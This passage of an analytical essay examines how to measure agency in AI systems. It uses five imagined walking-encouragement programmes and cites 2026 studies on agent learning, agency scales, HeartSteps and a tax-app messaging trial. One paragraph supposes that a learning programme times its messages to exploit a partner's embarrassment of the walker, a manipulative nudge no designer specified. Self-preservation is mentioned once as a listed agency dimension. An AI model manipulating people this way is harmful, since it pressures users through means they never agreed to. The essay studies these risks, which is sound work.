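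A and B resemble Darwinian creatures, because they improve only when their designers replace them. C is Skinnerian. D is harder to place, because it tests schedules in a model, as a Popperian creature does, but cannot learn from what happens next. In Dennett's tower, each kind of creature builds on the one below, and *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) likewise describes Skinnerian learning as an addition to Darwinian adaptation. Engineers, however, can give software the abilities of one level without those of the level below.

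MacDermott and colleagues place language models on the Gregorian level, because people can teach them things in a prompt and they learned a great deal from human writing during training. But a system that has learned a great deal from other people may still be poor at learning from its own experience.

### What language-model agents could learn in 2026

Tests published in 2026 show that these agents learn on the job, mostly by keeping records. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave agents with frozen weights an external memory to store verdicts on their work and later corrections. An agent built on Mistral Large succeeded on the first try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in a fixed set of documents. The memory also led to success on 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

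Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared keeping records of past attempts with changing the model's weights. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, series of related tasks, such as fixing faults in a single code repository. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. Keeping past attempts in the text the model reads raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning, which changed the weights after each round of attempts, raised it only to 51.6%.

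Agents that used the records looked up less information about their environment, which saved time, but they also often failed to inspect the task in front of them or check their work. Reinforcement learning partly restored both habits. E could develop the same fault. After learning that a friend likes walking on Tuesdays, it might stop checking whether she is free this Tuesday.

A high score after a month's work does not prove that an agent learned anything, because it may have been good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running the same agent with and without its earlier experience. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the experience delivers:

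Gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If E gets someone walking on 40% of days without its notes and on 55% with them, it gains 15 of a possible 60 percentage points, or 25%. The best system in the benchmark kept its whole history in its context and had an average gain of 25.4%, higher than systems with purpose-built memories. The models tested dated from spring 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

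One of Asawa and colleagues' tasks closely resembles the causal test. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and scores higher the fewer searches it needs. Halfway through, the database's table names and column formats change, and the agent has to notice that part of what it knows is out of date. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even when feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

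Learning that lasts through a change of task is harder still. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained a small model on three unrelated subjects in turn. A method that rewrites the model's instructions improved its performance on financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the model moved on to biology. Methods that change the weights by having the model learn partly from its own earlier behaviour kept more of their gains, but were poor at replacing outdated facts. Mirtaheri and colleagues had more success with records partly because their tasks shared an environment, so old experience stayed relevant. E's experience with one walker should stay relevant in a similar way, at least until the walker's life changes.

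*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on tasks that each consist of five linked assignments from a real profession. The best agent passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. All the agents had frozen weights. These figures are weaker evidence about learning than Asawa and colleagues' gain, because an agent can also fail an assignment that is too hard for it.

### A test protocol

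To test any version of the walking programme, the judge can change what one of its actions does and watch what happens. A simulated walker is better than a real one, because the test involves making the programme's advice worse for a while. Suppose the simulated walker responds to message Y 60% of the time and to message X 30% of the time. Once the programme has learned this, the judge runs copies of it under four conditions:

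| Condition | What the judge does | What a good updater does |
|---|---|---|
| Told | Swaps the two success rates and tells the programme | Switches to X at once |
| Not told | Swaps the rates and says nothing | Switches to X after enough failures |
| False alarm | Leaves the rates alone but arranges a short run of failures | Goes on sending mostly Y |
| No effect | Makes the walker ignore both messages and tells the programme | Stops adjusting its choice between them |

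The first two conditions test different abilities. C can learn of a change only from results, because it cannot read an announcement. E can read announcements but may be slow to notice a change that nobody mentions. D fails both conditions unless its designer gives it a new model.

Speed is the number of messages the programme sends before it mostly sends X. It should not be the only measure, because a programme that abandons a message after three failures would be very fast and often wrong. Even when Y works 60% of the time, three messages in a row have a 6.4% chance of failing.

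MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring quality by regret, which is how far a system's results fall short of the best possible. After the swap, each Y loses an average of 0.3 walks, so a programme that takes 20 days to switch loses six walks and one that switches at once loses none. The judge should also measure regret before the swap, because a programme that picks at random can look better than the slow learner afterwards. It loses only 4.5 walks in the 30 days after the swap, but it also lost 4.5 in the 30 days before.

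The judge should then repeat the test with the programme's notes deleted, to see whether the improvement came from stored experience. Swapping the rates back at the end shows whether the programme can reuse what it learned earlier or has to learn it again.

Testing with only one kind of change is not enough, because the designer may have prepared the system for it. MacDermott and colleagues distinguish robustness (how many changes in the world a system adapts to) from retargetability (how many changes of goal it adapts to). For E, the judge could have the friend move away, delay the messages by three hours, or replace the step target with a cycling target.

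The untold condition also has to run long enough. If C has already sent each message a hundred times, it will almost certainly send only Y in the month after the swap, and a judge who ended the test then would conclude that it cannot learn. A copy that has sent each message only ten times has a one-in-ten chance of trying X on the first day.

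## Combining the three dimensions into one judgement

Version C of the walking programme learns from its results but plans no further than the next message, while Version D plans a week of messages but doesn't learn. Even after a judge has tested what each can do, a health service choosing between them may ask which is more agentic. The answer is clear for some pairs of systems, but for others it depends on the judge's priorities.

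### From types to degrees

Brustoloni's 1991 taxonomy would class B as a regulation agent, which only reacts, D as a planning agent, and E as an adaptive agent, which plans and learns. C fits none of these categories because the taxonomy allows learning only in agents that plan. Franklin and Graesser mention the alternative of treating each feature separately and giving every combination its own category. C would then fit, because planning and learning would produce four categories instead of three. But yes-or-no features cannot distinguish an agent that plans two messages ahead from one that plans a week ahead.

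Miehling and colleagues use degrees. They define "functional agency" by three conditions and grade each of them:

- Action generation is reactive if the system uses only its current reading, stateful if it keeps a running summary of the situation, and epistemic if it draws on flexible, abstract knowledge.
- The outcome model can cover associations (what tends to go with what), interventions (what an action would bring about) or counterfactuals (what would have happened after a different action).
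- Adaptation is contextual if behaviour changes with the context, parametric if the rule linking situations to actions changes, and reflective if the system reconsiders how it learns.

They apply the scheme to five examples, arranged here from lowest to highest:

| System | Action generation | Outcome model | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Reactive | None | None |
| Language model | Stateful | Association | Contextual |
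| Self-driving car | Stateful | Intervention | Contextual |
| Robotic gripper | Stateful | Intervention | Parametric |
| Human | Epistemic | Counterfactual | Reflective |

Each system is at least as high in every column as the one above it, so the five form a single ranking.

The entry for language models is out of date. In early 2025 Miehling and colleagues wrote that these models could mimic causal reasoning in familiar settings but did not actually reason causally. Programming agents now routinely reason about interventions when they guess why a program is failing, change one line and run it again to test the guess.

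The entry also describes a model on its own, whereas Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat agency as a property of a whole configuration: the model, the software that runs it, the environment, and the person or institution that delegates the task. They cite programming agents whose performance changed with the commands available to them, even when the model stayed the same.

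A judge who scored E's model, loop and tools together could reasonably move it up to "epistemic" and "intervention" but keep it at "contextual" because its weights are frozen. E would then rank above the gripper in the first column and below it in the third, so the single ranking would no longer hold.

The scheme also measures slightly different things from flexible choice and planning. A system can keep state and still have only one action available, and a gripper can predict the result of a grasp without comparing sequences of grasps.

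### Scoring the five walking programmes

A scale for the walking programmes could have four levels on each dimension:

| Score | Flexible action choice | Planning | Policy updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the same thing in every situation | Considers only the next action | Never changes its policy |
| 1 | Selects from a short list that designers wrote | Compares pairs of actions | Makes changes that last for one conversation |
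| 2 | Also settles details such as wording or recipient | Compares longer sequences | Makes lasting changes, but reliably from only one source, results or news |
| 3 | Composes courses of action from general tools | Compares whole weeks of actions | Makes lasting changes reliably from both results and news |

The five versions would score as follows:

| Version | Flexible action choice | Planning | Policy updating |
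|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A is not an agent and is in the table only as a baseline. B gets 1 for choice because it sends a reminder on some days and not on others. C also gets 1, although it has four messages and B has one, because both select from a list that somebody else wrote. C's running tally changes its policy permanently, but C cannot read an announcement, so it gets 2 for updating. D's messages also come from a prewritten list. It gets 3 for planning because it compares schedules for the whole week, and 0 for updating because its model of the walker is fixed.

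E's score for choice is the easiest to defend, since nobody specified the call to the hiking group in advance. Its 2 for planning is provisional. To arrange a walk with a friend, E has to consider the calendar, the invitation and the reminder together, but it doesn't have to compare whole weeks. It could write a short program to do that, and a judge who sees it do so should raise the score to 3. E gets 2 for updating because it acts on new information at once and can save it, but agents tested in 2026 often kept beliefs that feedback had shown to be wrong.

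### Dominance and weights

One system dominates another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The dominant system is more agentic, however the judge weights the dimensions.

Dominance ranks eight of the ten possible pairs. B dominates A. C and D each dominate both A and B, and E dominates A, B and C. Dominance does not rank C against D, or D against E.

For those two pairs, the judge needs weights. If w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the weights on choice, planning and updating, a system's total is:

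Total = w₁ × choice + w₂ × planning + w₃ × updating

With equal weights, D scores 4 and C scores 3. Doubling the weight on updating raises C to 5 and leaves D at 4. C scores higher than D whenever the weight on updating is more than one and a half times the weight on planning.

The right weights depend on why someone is asking, so further tests of C and D cannot determine them. A health service that wants the programme to keep behaving as it did during inspection would weight updating heavily. One that worries about messages whose combined effect appears only after several days would give more weight to planning.

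The ranking of D and E depends less on the weights. With equal weights, E scores 7 and D scores 4, and D comes out ahead only if planning counts more than twice as much as the other two dimensions combined. Few people would defend such weights, so it is fairly safe to call E more agentic than D. When neither system dominates, the judge should therefore report the weights at which the order changes, so that readers can see how much the ranking depends on them.

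### Whether the scores can be added

Dominance requires only that each level be higher than the one below it. Adding scores also requires the steps between levels to be equal, and a step in planning to be comparable with a step in updating. The scale guarantees neither. Relabelling the levels of updating as 0, 1, 4 and 5 would keep their order and so would not affect dominance, but C would now beat D by 5 to 4 with equal weights.

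*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) averages ratings on seven dimensions and acknowledges this weakness. The programming agent Claude Code averages 2.29 out of 5 while working on a task, and ChatGPT averages 1.57, but ChatGPT rates higher for keeping its memory and identity between sessions.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that under any weighted average, one system can rank above another despite being worse on a critical dimension. Suppose three dimensions count equally and scores run from 0 to 1. A system that scores 1, 1 and 0 averages 0.67, so it ranks above a system that scores 0.6 on all three.

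The paper concludes that a combined score may be used to rank systems that already meet every requirement, but should not be used to decide whether they meet them. If the health service needs a programme that never changes after inspection, C is unsuitable however high its combined score.

A single scale can also hide differences by giving different systems the same score. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined pairs of permission sets in which neither set covered the other. Microsoft's own privilege scale rated 67% of these pairs equal in one mode and 74% in another. This is partly because the scale is coarse, since it also tied most pairs in which one set did cover the other. But a tie between C and D would mislead on any scale, because a user who swapped one for the other would notice the difference within a week or two.

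Adding also assumes that the dimensions are separate, so that no ability counts twice. MacDermott and colleagues leave open whether all the other dimensions follow from a set of mutually independent ones. C and D show that planning and updating can exist without each other. A programme could also update without choosing flexibly, by learning which message works best overall and sending it every day. Planning is less separate from choice, because a system with only one possible action has no sequences of actions to compare.

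Scores on the dimensions may also rise together. A better language model could raise E's scores for both planning and updating, and the total would count one improvement twice.

A sum also ignores how abilities combine. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* holds that the characteristics it lists increase agency "particularly in combination". Planning adds little to a programme that can only send a reminder or stay silent, but a great deal to one that can email and phone people. Multiplying the scores would account for this, but it would give B, C and D zero, the same as A.

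Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that an agent needs at least five elements: perception, intent, a weighing of what matters in the situation, constraint and feedback. A system that lacks any of them is not an agent, however capable it is, and degrees of agency begin only above this minimum. Ferreira thus rejects the idea that agency is a sum of components. Some of the elements are hard to test for, but it is sensible to check for all five before judging the degree of agency, because this prevents a program from making up for a missing essential with a high score elsewhere.

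The three scores are therefore best reported separately, as a profile. A weighted total is useful for roughly ranking many systems, as long as the judge publishes the profile and the weights with it.

### What other lists add

According to Zhu and Cai, people call a system "more agentic" for at least four reasons: it has a stronger model, richer software around the model, a longer-running task, or access to a more consequential environment. None of these implies the others, and lists of dimensions differ partly in which of the four they capture.

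*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* lists underspecification, long-term planning, goal-directedness and directness of impact. Underspecification is close to flexible choice, but nothing on the list corresponds to policy updating. Directness of impact is how far a system's actions affect the world without a person in between. The paper compares a search engine, whose user has to open and read each result, with a system that compiles a whole literature review on a given topic.

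According to the paper, directness is close to autonomy. But if E's user adds an approval button, E's impact becomes less direct while its scores stay at 3, 2 and 2. Directness should therefore be reported separately from the profile, but it still matters a great deal, because the button gives someone a chance to stop a tactless email before the friend reads it.

Choosing a list of dimensions is also a way of choosing weights. MacDermott and colleagues list eight dimensions: degrees of freedom, influence, coherence, self-preservation, and the speed, effectiveness, robustness and retargetability of adaptation. Four of these concern adaptation, so a judge who weighted all eight equally would give adaptation half of the total. Updating gets only a third when the three dimensions used for the walking programmes are weighted equally.

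Coherence is how consistently a system pursues the same goal from one decision to the next. MacDermott and colleagues contrast governments, which can pursue a building project for decades, with early language-model agents, which soon strayed from their goals.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose a related dimension, goal persistence, as one of three that regulators could measure. A persistent system keeps pursuing its goal when it meets an obstacle, changing its approach if necessary. The other two are preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks) and independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking for clarification).

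Boddy and Joseph want to measure all three dimensions inside the model and adjust them with "agency sliders", but they have not yet tested whether this works. Their examples suggest that one overall limit on agency would be too crude, since they would want an agent that runs critical infrastructure to be persistent but not very independent.

Persistence is the most important thing the three-part profile leaves out. Suppose a friend turns down E's invitation to go for a walk. One version of E might drop the idea, while another might write to her again the next day and then try the walker's brother and three colleagues. Both versions could score 3, 2 and 2, but the difference between them may matter more to the friend than any of the scores.

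A judge can test persistence by putting obstacles and distractions in the system's way. *Defining AI Agents* describes a protocol that checks whether a goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect the system. The lowest level of its scale is purely reactive behaviour. At the next level, the system can restate its goal but is easily diverted from it.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* grades autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and publishes profiles instead of totals:

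| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude ranks above ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo, however the three dimensions are weighted. The order within the other three pairs depends on the weights. For example, Waymo leads Claude by 14 to 13 when the scores are simply added, but Claude leads by 19 to 18 when the weight on generality is tripled.

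The efficacy score in this list combines the size of a system's effects with the kind of environment it acts in, which can be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that people stand between the system and the physical world. A system with limited powers in the physical world gets the same score as one with intermediate powers in a mediated environment. The same model can therefore have very different profiles in different products.

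Presgraves's scale also covers what a system does when nobody is using it, by rating each dimension once for active periods and once for idle ones. To score a 4 for idle periods, a system must still do something after the judge removes every request, schedule and outside event that could trigger it. Claude Code averages 2.29 when active and 0.57 when idle, and everything it does while idle comes from schedules that users set up.

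The test is more convincing than the results, because Presgraves was the only rater and also developed Airi, the companion program that was the only system to pass. A rater who regarded Airi's internal clock as a schedule would cap the affected ratings at 2.

The scale can also reverse a ranking. Version A fits the scale's description of level 2 for social agency, "scheduled or rule-based social outreach", while ChatGPT gets level 1. Version A scores higher because it contacts someone without being asked, even though it doesn't choose what to send.

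The following table matches each list to the three dimensions:

| List | Flexible choice | Planning | Updating | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* | Underspecification | Long-term planning | None | Directness of impact, goal-directedness |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Degrees of freedom | No separate dimension | Four aspects of adaptation | Influence, coherence, self-preservation |
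| *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* | Generality, in part | Goal complexity, in part | None | Autonomy, efficacy |
| Boddy and Joseph | None | None | None | Goal persistence, preference rigidity, independent operation |
| Presgraves | Environmental agency, in part | Goal formation, in part | Temporal persistence, in part | Behaviour when idle |

### The objection that agency is not a property of a system

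All these lists assume that a system has a certain amount of agency. Timaite and Castelle reject this in *Agents without Agency* (2025). Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is a status that people give one another, and sometimes machines. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn: "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether D or E has more agency.

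Their account of agency has two parts. Flexibility is the capacity to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent and ask for its reasons, and that it has rights and duties. Timaite and Castelle examined six 1990s definitions of an agent and found that five, including Franklin and Graesser's, left out accountability. They also cite an experiment in which some people regarded a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not.

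They direct the argument at two of the lists above, objecting that *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* treats agency as something that can increase without defining it, and that *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* adopts computer scientists' definitions uncritically. They also see a political danger in the public coming to believe that a product acts for itself, because the company that sells it can then blame the product when something goes wrong.

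The objection is partly right, because an agency score depends on the tools, the environment and the observer's frame as well as the model. But depending on these is different from depending on what people think of the system. E will send the same emails even if the walker regards it as a toy and her friend regards it as a colleague.

The best reply is that flexibility concerns what a system will do, while accountability concerns who must answer for it. If agency depends on accountability, a court ruling that the health service alone was accountable for E's emails might change E's agency, but it would not change E's choice of recipients, timing or wording. Anyone trying to predict E's interventions needs a measure that stays the same when only the law changes.

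Timaite and Castelle's account allows such a measure, because the three dimensions overlap with what they call flexibility. If they prefer to reserve "agency" for something social, a judge could call the scores a flexibility profile, and every comparison would still be valid.

The political danger is real, but refusing to measure systems would not remove it. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* separates agency from responsibility, and notes that the law can already hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. It adds that people who rule out machine agency in principle may not notice when they hand decisions to machines. A high score for E is therefore a reason for the health service to supervise it more closely, and the health service remains responsible for the emails E sends.

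## Finding out which parts of an intervention the system chooses

Version E's profile of 3, 2 and 2 shows what it can do, but not what it will be allowed to decide in a particular job. One health service might let E write to anyone in the walker's address book. Another might give E three approved contacts and no phone, and so keep two large decisions for itself. To find out what a service has left to E, a judge can divide the intervention into separate decisions and ask who made each one and when.

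### Eight decisions

Nearly every intervention involves these decisions:

- whether to act at all
- on whom to act
- when to act
- what kind of means to use, such as a message, a phone call or a change to the calendar
- what content to give it
- how strongly to push
- in what order to take the steps, if there are several
- when to stop

A designer can make a decision before launch, a user can make it at set-up, or the system can make it while running. The decision can also be left to chance, as in the diabetes programme that picks at random among suitable messages.

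The judge also has to separate choosing from carrying out somebody else's choice. B works out at noon whether to send a reminder, but its designer can read the answer for any step count off the rule. D's designer wrote a model instead of a schedule, and would have to run the program to learn which of thousands of schedules it picks. The table below therefore credits B's reminder to the designer and D's schedule to D:

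| Decision | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to act | Designer | Designer's rule | Designer | System | System |
| On whom | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer | System |
| When | Designer | Designer | Designer | System | System |
| Kind of means | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer | System |
| Content | Designer | Designer | System, from four messages | System, from a list | System |
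| How strongly | Designer | Designer | Designer | System, by the number of messages | System |
| In what order | Does not arise | Does not arise | Nobody | System | System |
| When to stop | Designer | Designer | Designer | Designer | System, by default |

The designers made their decisions before launch, and the systems make theirs while running. The walker can delete the app but makes none of these decisions.

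C's messages arrive in some order, but nobody chose that order, because C picks them one day at a time and never compares one order with another. E's instruction leaves a different kind of gap, because it sets a daily target but no end date. If the walker breaks an ankle, E decides whether to carry on. The health service never decided to give E that power, but it didn't mention stopping, which is easy to leave out of a one-sentence instruction.

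The number of decisions a system makes is a poor measure of how much those decisions matter. D makes five of the eight, but it can only send its designer's messages to one person. A system that makes only one decision, whom to act on, can involve people who never agreed to take part.

### Just-in-time adaptive interventions

The table is easiest to fill in for just-in-time adaptive interventions, such as the programme for people giving up smoking, because their designers have to write down the answers as decision points, options, tailoring variables and decision rules.

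*Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health* gives the example of prompting an adult with social anxiety to approach others while in a public place. The phone detects when the adult is in a public place, but a person decided that this was the right time for the prompt.

B is typical of these programmes. Guan (2026) reviewed 61 such programmes for adolescents and young adults, covering drug and alcohol use, mental health and physical illness. Their decision rules typically compared symptoms with a threshold, and the decision points usually came once a day or after a particular event.

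### HeartSteps

HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short bouts of activity. Researchers have rebuilt it several times, and comparing the versions shows a change in who or what makes a decision.

In the first trial, 37 inactive adults used the app for 42 days. Each participant picked five times of day, roughly two and a half hours apart. At each of these times the app decided at random whether to send anything, with a 60% chance of sending some kind of suggestion (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*). If the sensors showed that the person was already walking, the app sent nothing (*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*).

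This is a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each person repeatedly, where an ordinary trial randomises them only once. It could randomise each person up to 210 times, for a possible total of nearly 7,800 randomisations across all participants. This let the researchers measure how a single decision about whether to act affected the next half hour.

On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the usual 253 per half hour, a 14% rise that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Suggestions to go for a walk raised the count by 24%, while suggestions to break up a spell of sitting had no detectable effect. The walking suggestions more than doubled the step count at the start of the trial, but their effect shrank over the following weeks.

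Whether this version of HeartSteps acted was random, with probabilities set by its designers, so no part of the system made that choice. The randomization made it possible to measure the effect of acting.

A later version replaced the fixed odds with a learning algorithm, which Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019) describe in *Personalized HeartSteps*. It was for people with mildly raised blood pressure and ran for 90 days. At each of the participant's five times, the algorithm set the probability of sending a suggestion:

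P(send) = P(benefit now > cost later), kept between 0.1 and 0.8

The benefit is the predicted gain in steps over the next 30 minutes, on a logarithmic scale. The cost is the predicted loss from wearing the person out with suggestions. To estimate it, the algorithm keeps a running "dosage":

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision point

Someone who received a suggestion at every decision point would approach a dosage of 20. Each suggestion's contribution halves after about 14 decision points, or just under three days.

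Even when the algorithm calculates a 95% chance that sending a suggestion is worthwhile, it sends one with a probability of only 80%. When it calculates a 95% chance that sending is a mistake, it still sends one with a probability of 10%. A participant who is available at all five times therefore gets between half a suggestion and four suggestions a day on average, whatever the algorithm has learned about them, and the algorithm cannot choose to stop sending them suggestions altogether. The designers wanted this randomness so that the algorithm would keep learning and they could analyse the data afterwards.

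So the learning version decided only whether to act, within limits. Participants chose the times, and the designers decided the rest, including the reward, which facts about the person the algorithm could use, and a block on sending anything to someone who might be driving.

Even that one decision depended partly on chance. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined how much of the apparent tailoring the algorithm had learned. It gives the algorithm's lower limit as 20%, not 10%. Of the 63 participants with enough usable data, 18 had forecasts that were almost all in the same direction. The algorithm kept predicting that a suggestion would help 17 of them and would not help the other. Such consistent forecasts could suggest that the algorithm had learned what suited these 18 people.

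To check, Ghosh and colleagues simulated each person 500 times, assuming that suggestions had no effect, and reran the algorithm on each simulation. For 13 of the 18, a pattern that one-sided hardly ever appeared in the simulations, so the algorithm had probably learned something. The other five patterns could easily have come from the algorithm's random draws.

The same method showed which facts the algorithm had used. Its forecasts depended on how regular a person's activity was at that time of day for more people than in any simulated trial. They depended on the person's app use no more often than chance would produce, although the designers had expected app use to matter. The simulations assume that the algorithm's simple model of step counts is correct, and Ghosh and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

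Between versions of HeartSteps, people took back control of the whole design. Gazi and colleagues report that the team has removed options that did not work, changed the outcome the algorithm optimizes, added sensors and recruited different kinds of participant. The team has deployed the system four times and is preparing a fifth deployment. A table showing who decides each part of the intervention therefore applies to only one version.

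### A tax app with 6.4 million users

*Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (Jeunen and Wheeler, 2025) reports a far larger test, in which software made several decisions at once. The test ran for two months of a 2025 filing season in an app that helps people file their income tax. It randomly split the app's 6.4 million users into two equal groups.

The control group got messages according to fixed schedules and rules that staff had refined over years for different kinds of customer. For the other group, software chose when to contact each user, which channel to use (email, phone notification or in-app message) and which variant of the message to send. Variants differed in tone, incentive or requested action. The software learned by Thompson sampling, as C did, and started with no experience. The same rules on who could receive messages applied to both groups.

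The software's messages led to 21% fewer unsubscriptions than the rule-based ones, with a 90% confidence interval of about 20% to 22%. Users in the software's group also tended to file earlier, especially between three weeks and one week before the deadline. The other group had caught up by the deadline, so the software seems to have changed when people filed rather than how many filed.

Jeunen and Wheeler work for Aampe, the company that makes the software. They acknowledge that some users triggered several unsubscriptions, which makes the figures less exact for individuals. They also contradict themselves. In their results they rule out a lower volume of messages as the explanation, but in their conclusions they credit the software with "fewer total interventions". If it did send fewer, the useful decision may have been whether to send a message at all, and the choices of channel and wording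 may have added little.

The trial compared one whole system with another, so it could not have separated the effects of these decisions. Randomising only the channel, as HeartSteps randomised whether to send a message, would have shown how much the choice of channel affected the outcome.

Here is how the real systems divide six of the decisions:

| Decision | HeartSteps, first trial | HeartSteps, learning version | Tax app |
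|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to act | Chance | System, within limits | System |
| On whom | Designers | Designers | Company's rules |
| When | Participant, at set-up | Participant, at set-up | System |
| Kind of means | Designers | Designers | System, from three channels |
| Content | Chance picked the type, designers the text | Designers | System, from a set of variants |
| When to stop | Designers, after 42 days | Designers, after 90 days | End of the season, or the user by unsubscribing |

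The tax software decides more of the intervention than HeartSteps does, but both choose from a menu that people drew up. Jeunen and Wheeler do not say who wrote the variants, but the software only picked among them. It could not take an action outside the menu, such as phoning a user's accountant. They call the software "agentic", but in this respect it is much closer to C than to E.

### Nudges that nobody specified

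People who write the menu of actions for a system may not foresee what it will do with them. A nudge, as the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein define it, changes behaviour in a predictable way without forbidding anything or altering incentives much. A well-known example is making organ donation the default, which somebody has to decide to do. *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children (2023)* argues that a system that learns from rewards can arrive at a nudge by itself, in a way that nobody can clearly trace back to the design. Its examples include the order of posts in a social media feed. The argument is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiment in which a system develops such a nudge.

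But one is easy to imagine. Suppose C's designer also lets it pick the hour, and after two months C sends nearly every message at 6:40 in the evening, when the walker's partner gets home. The partner sees the phone light up, and the walker goes out to avoid a remark. The designer supplied the messages, the hours and the measured goal but never thought of using embarrassment, and C has no information about the partner.

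The table shows that C chose the timing. It is harder to tell whether C chose to embarrass the walker. C did not represent embarrassment, but it keeps to 6:40 because of what embarrassment does to the step count. The causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed for agents can help answer this. If the partner changes shifts and C drifts away from 6:40, then C was using that hour for its effect on the walker. If the messages go out at 6:40 only because the server is less busy then, the effect on the walker is accidental, and C will keep to 6:40 when the partner's shifts change.

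The designer still decides which parts of the intervention C can choose. C could find the awkward hour only because somebody let it choose the time, and the designer can take that choice away by fixing the time again.

### Menus too large to read

Selecting and inventing can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose a programme builds each message from one of five openings, ten reasons to walk, ten suggestions and four closing lines. It can send 2,000 different messages, more than most designers would check, but somebody could read the 29 lines they are built from in a minute or two. It is better to ask whether somebody could have read the menu with this use in mind than to count its items. E's town may have only six hiking groups, but nobody listed them as possible interventions.

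Reading the menu isn't a complete safeguard. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility*, Hofer, Song and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from the month-long messaging experiment in which a bandit, a language model or both handled the daily message. One complaint was about getting a generic reply after telling the app that a close relative had died. A psychologist had written the stock messages, and they were suitable for an ordinary day.

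A system can both select and invent when it produces a single message. The language model in that experiment, for example, picked one of the four preset message types and then wrote the message. Song and colleagues treat the types as a finite set and the possible messages as an infinite one. The judge can record the two choices separately.

### Letting the system set form and strength

Few of the systems above have much control over how strongly they intervene. In *When Should an AI Act?*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent adapt both the form and the strength of its intervention to the user's situation, rather than treat intervention as simply on or off.

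Their model separates the scene, which anyone can observe, from the context, which is what the scene means to the person in it. The same living room calls for different behaviour if it belongs to a friend. The agent then considers what makes an action likely, including the person's attitude, opportunities, abilities and motivation, and whether anything will trigger the action. It might give information if the person doesn't know how to do something, or change their surroundings if they lack the opportunity.

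For a walker who sits at a desk until seven, this would mean that E should stop explaining the benefits of exercise and move a meeting instead. That would probably help more, but it is also a stronger intervention, and E would be choosing it by guessing why the person isn't walking. Jung and colleagues have not yet tested the model, and a phone cannot observe what the context means to someone. A wrong guess would matter less in C, where the worst result is an irrelevant message.

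They want users to be able to defer, reject or modify whatever the agent suggests. In principle, this returns the final decision to the user for every row of the table.

### Approval without examination

Suppose E needs the walker's approval for each email, and she taps "yes" to all of them without reading. In practice she decided only that E's emails may go out, and she decided that at set-up or soon after. E chose the recipients, the timing and the words, although formally she decided those too.

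The judge can measure this by mixing some faulty proposals into a test that the walker has agreed to, such as an invitation for three in the morning or one to a friend who has moved abroad. If she approves 98% of the sound proposals and 96% of the faulty ones, her approval barely depends on what E proposes, and the decisions should be listed as E's in the table. If she approves 98% of the sound proposals but only 10% of the faulty ones, she is deciding what goes out.

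Even a careful reader has less control than it seems, because E decides which options to offer. If E offers a walk with a neighbour, a walk with a colleague or a walk alone, the user makes a real choice among the three, but E has already left out other activities, such as swimming. In HeartSteps and the tax app, by contrast, people drew up the options and software picked from them. The judge should therefore record who made the list as well as who picked from it. A user who often rewrites proposals, or asks for something E did not offer, helps make the list as well as picking from it.

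### Records and experiments that show who chose

Results alone cannot show who made a choice. Hofer and colleagues' experiment makes this plain, because it varied who picked the type of message separately from who worded it. Participants rated each message for helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Who picked the type | Who worded the message | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Psychologist | 2.62 |
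| Bandit | Psychologist | 2.76 |
| Bandit | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model | Language model | 3.79 |
| Language model with past messages and ratings | Language model with past messages and ratings | 3.89 |

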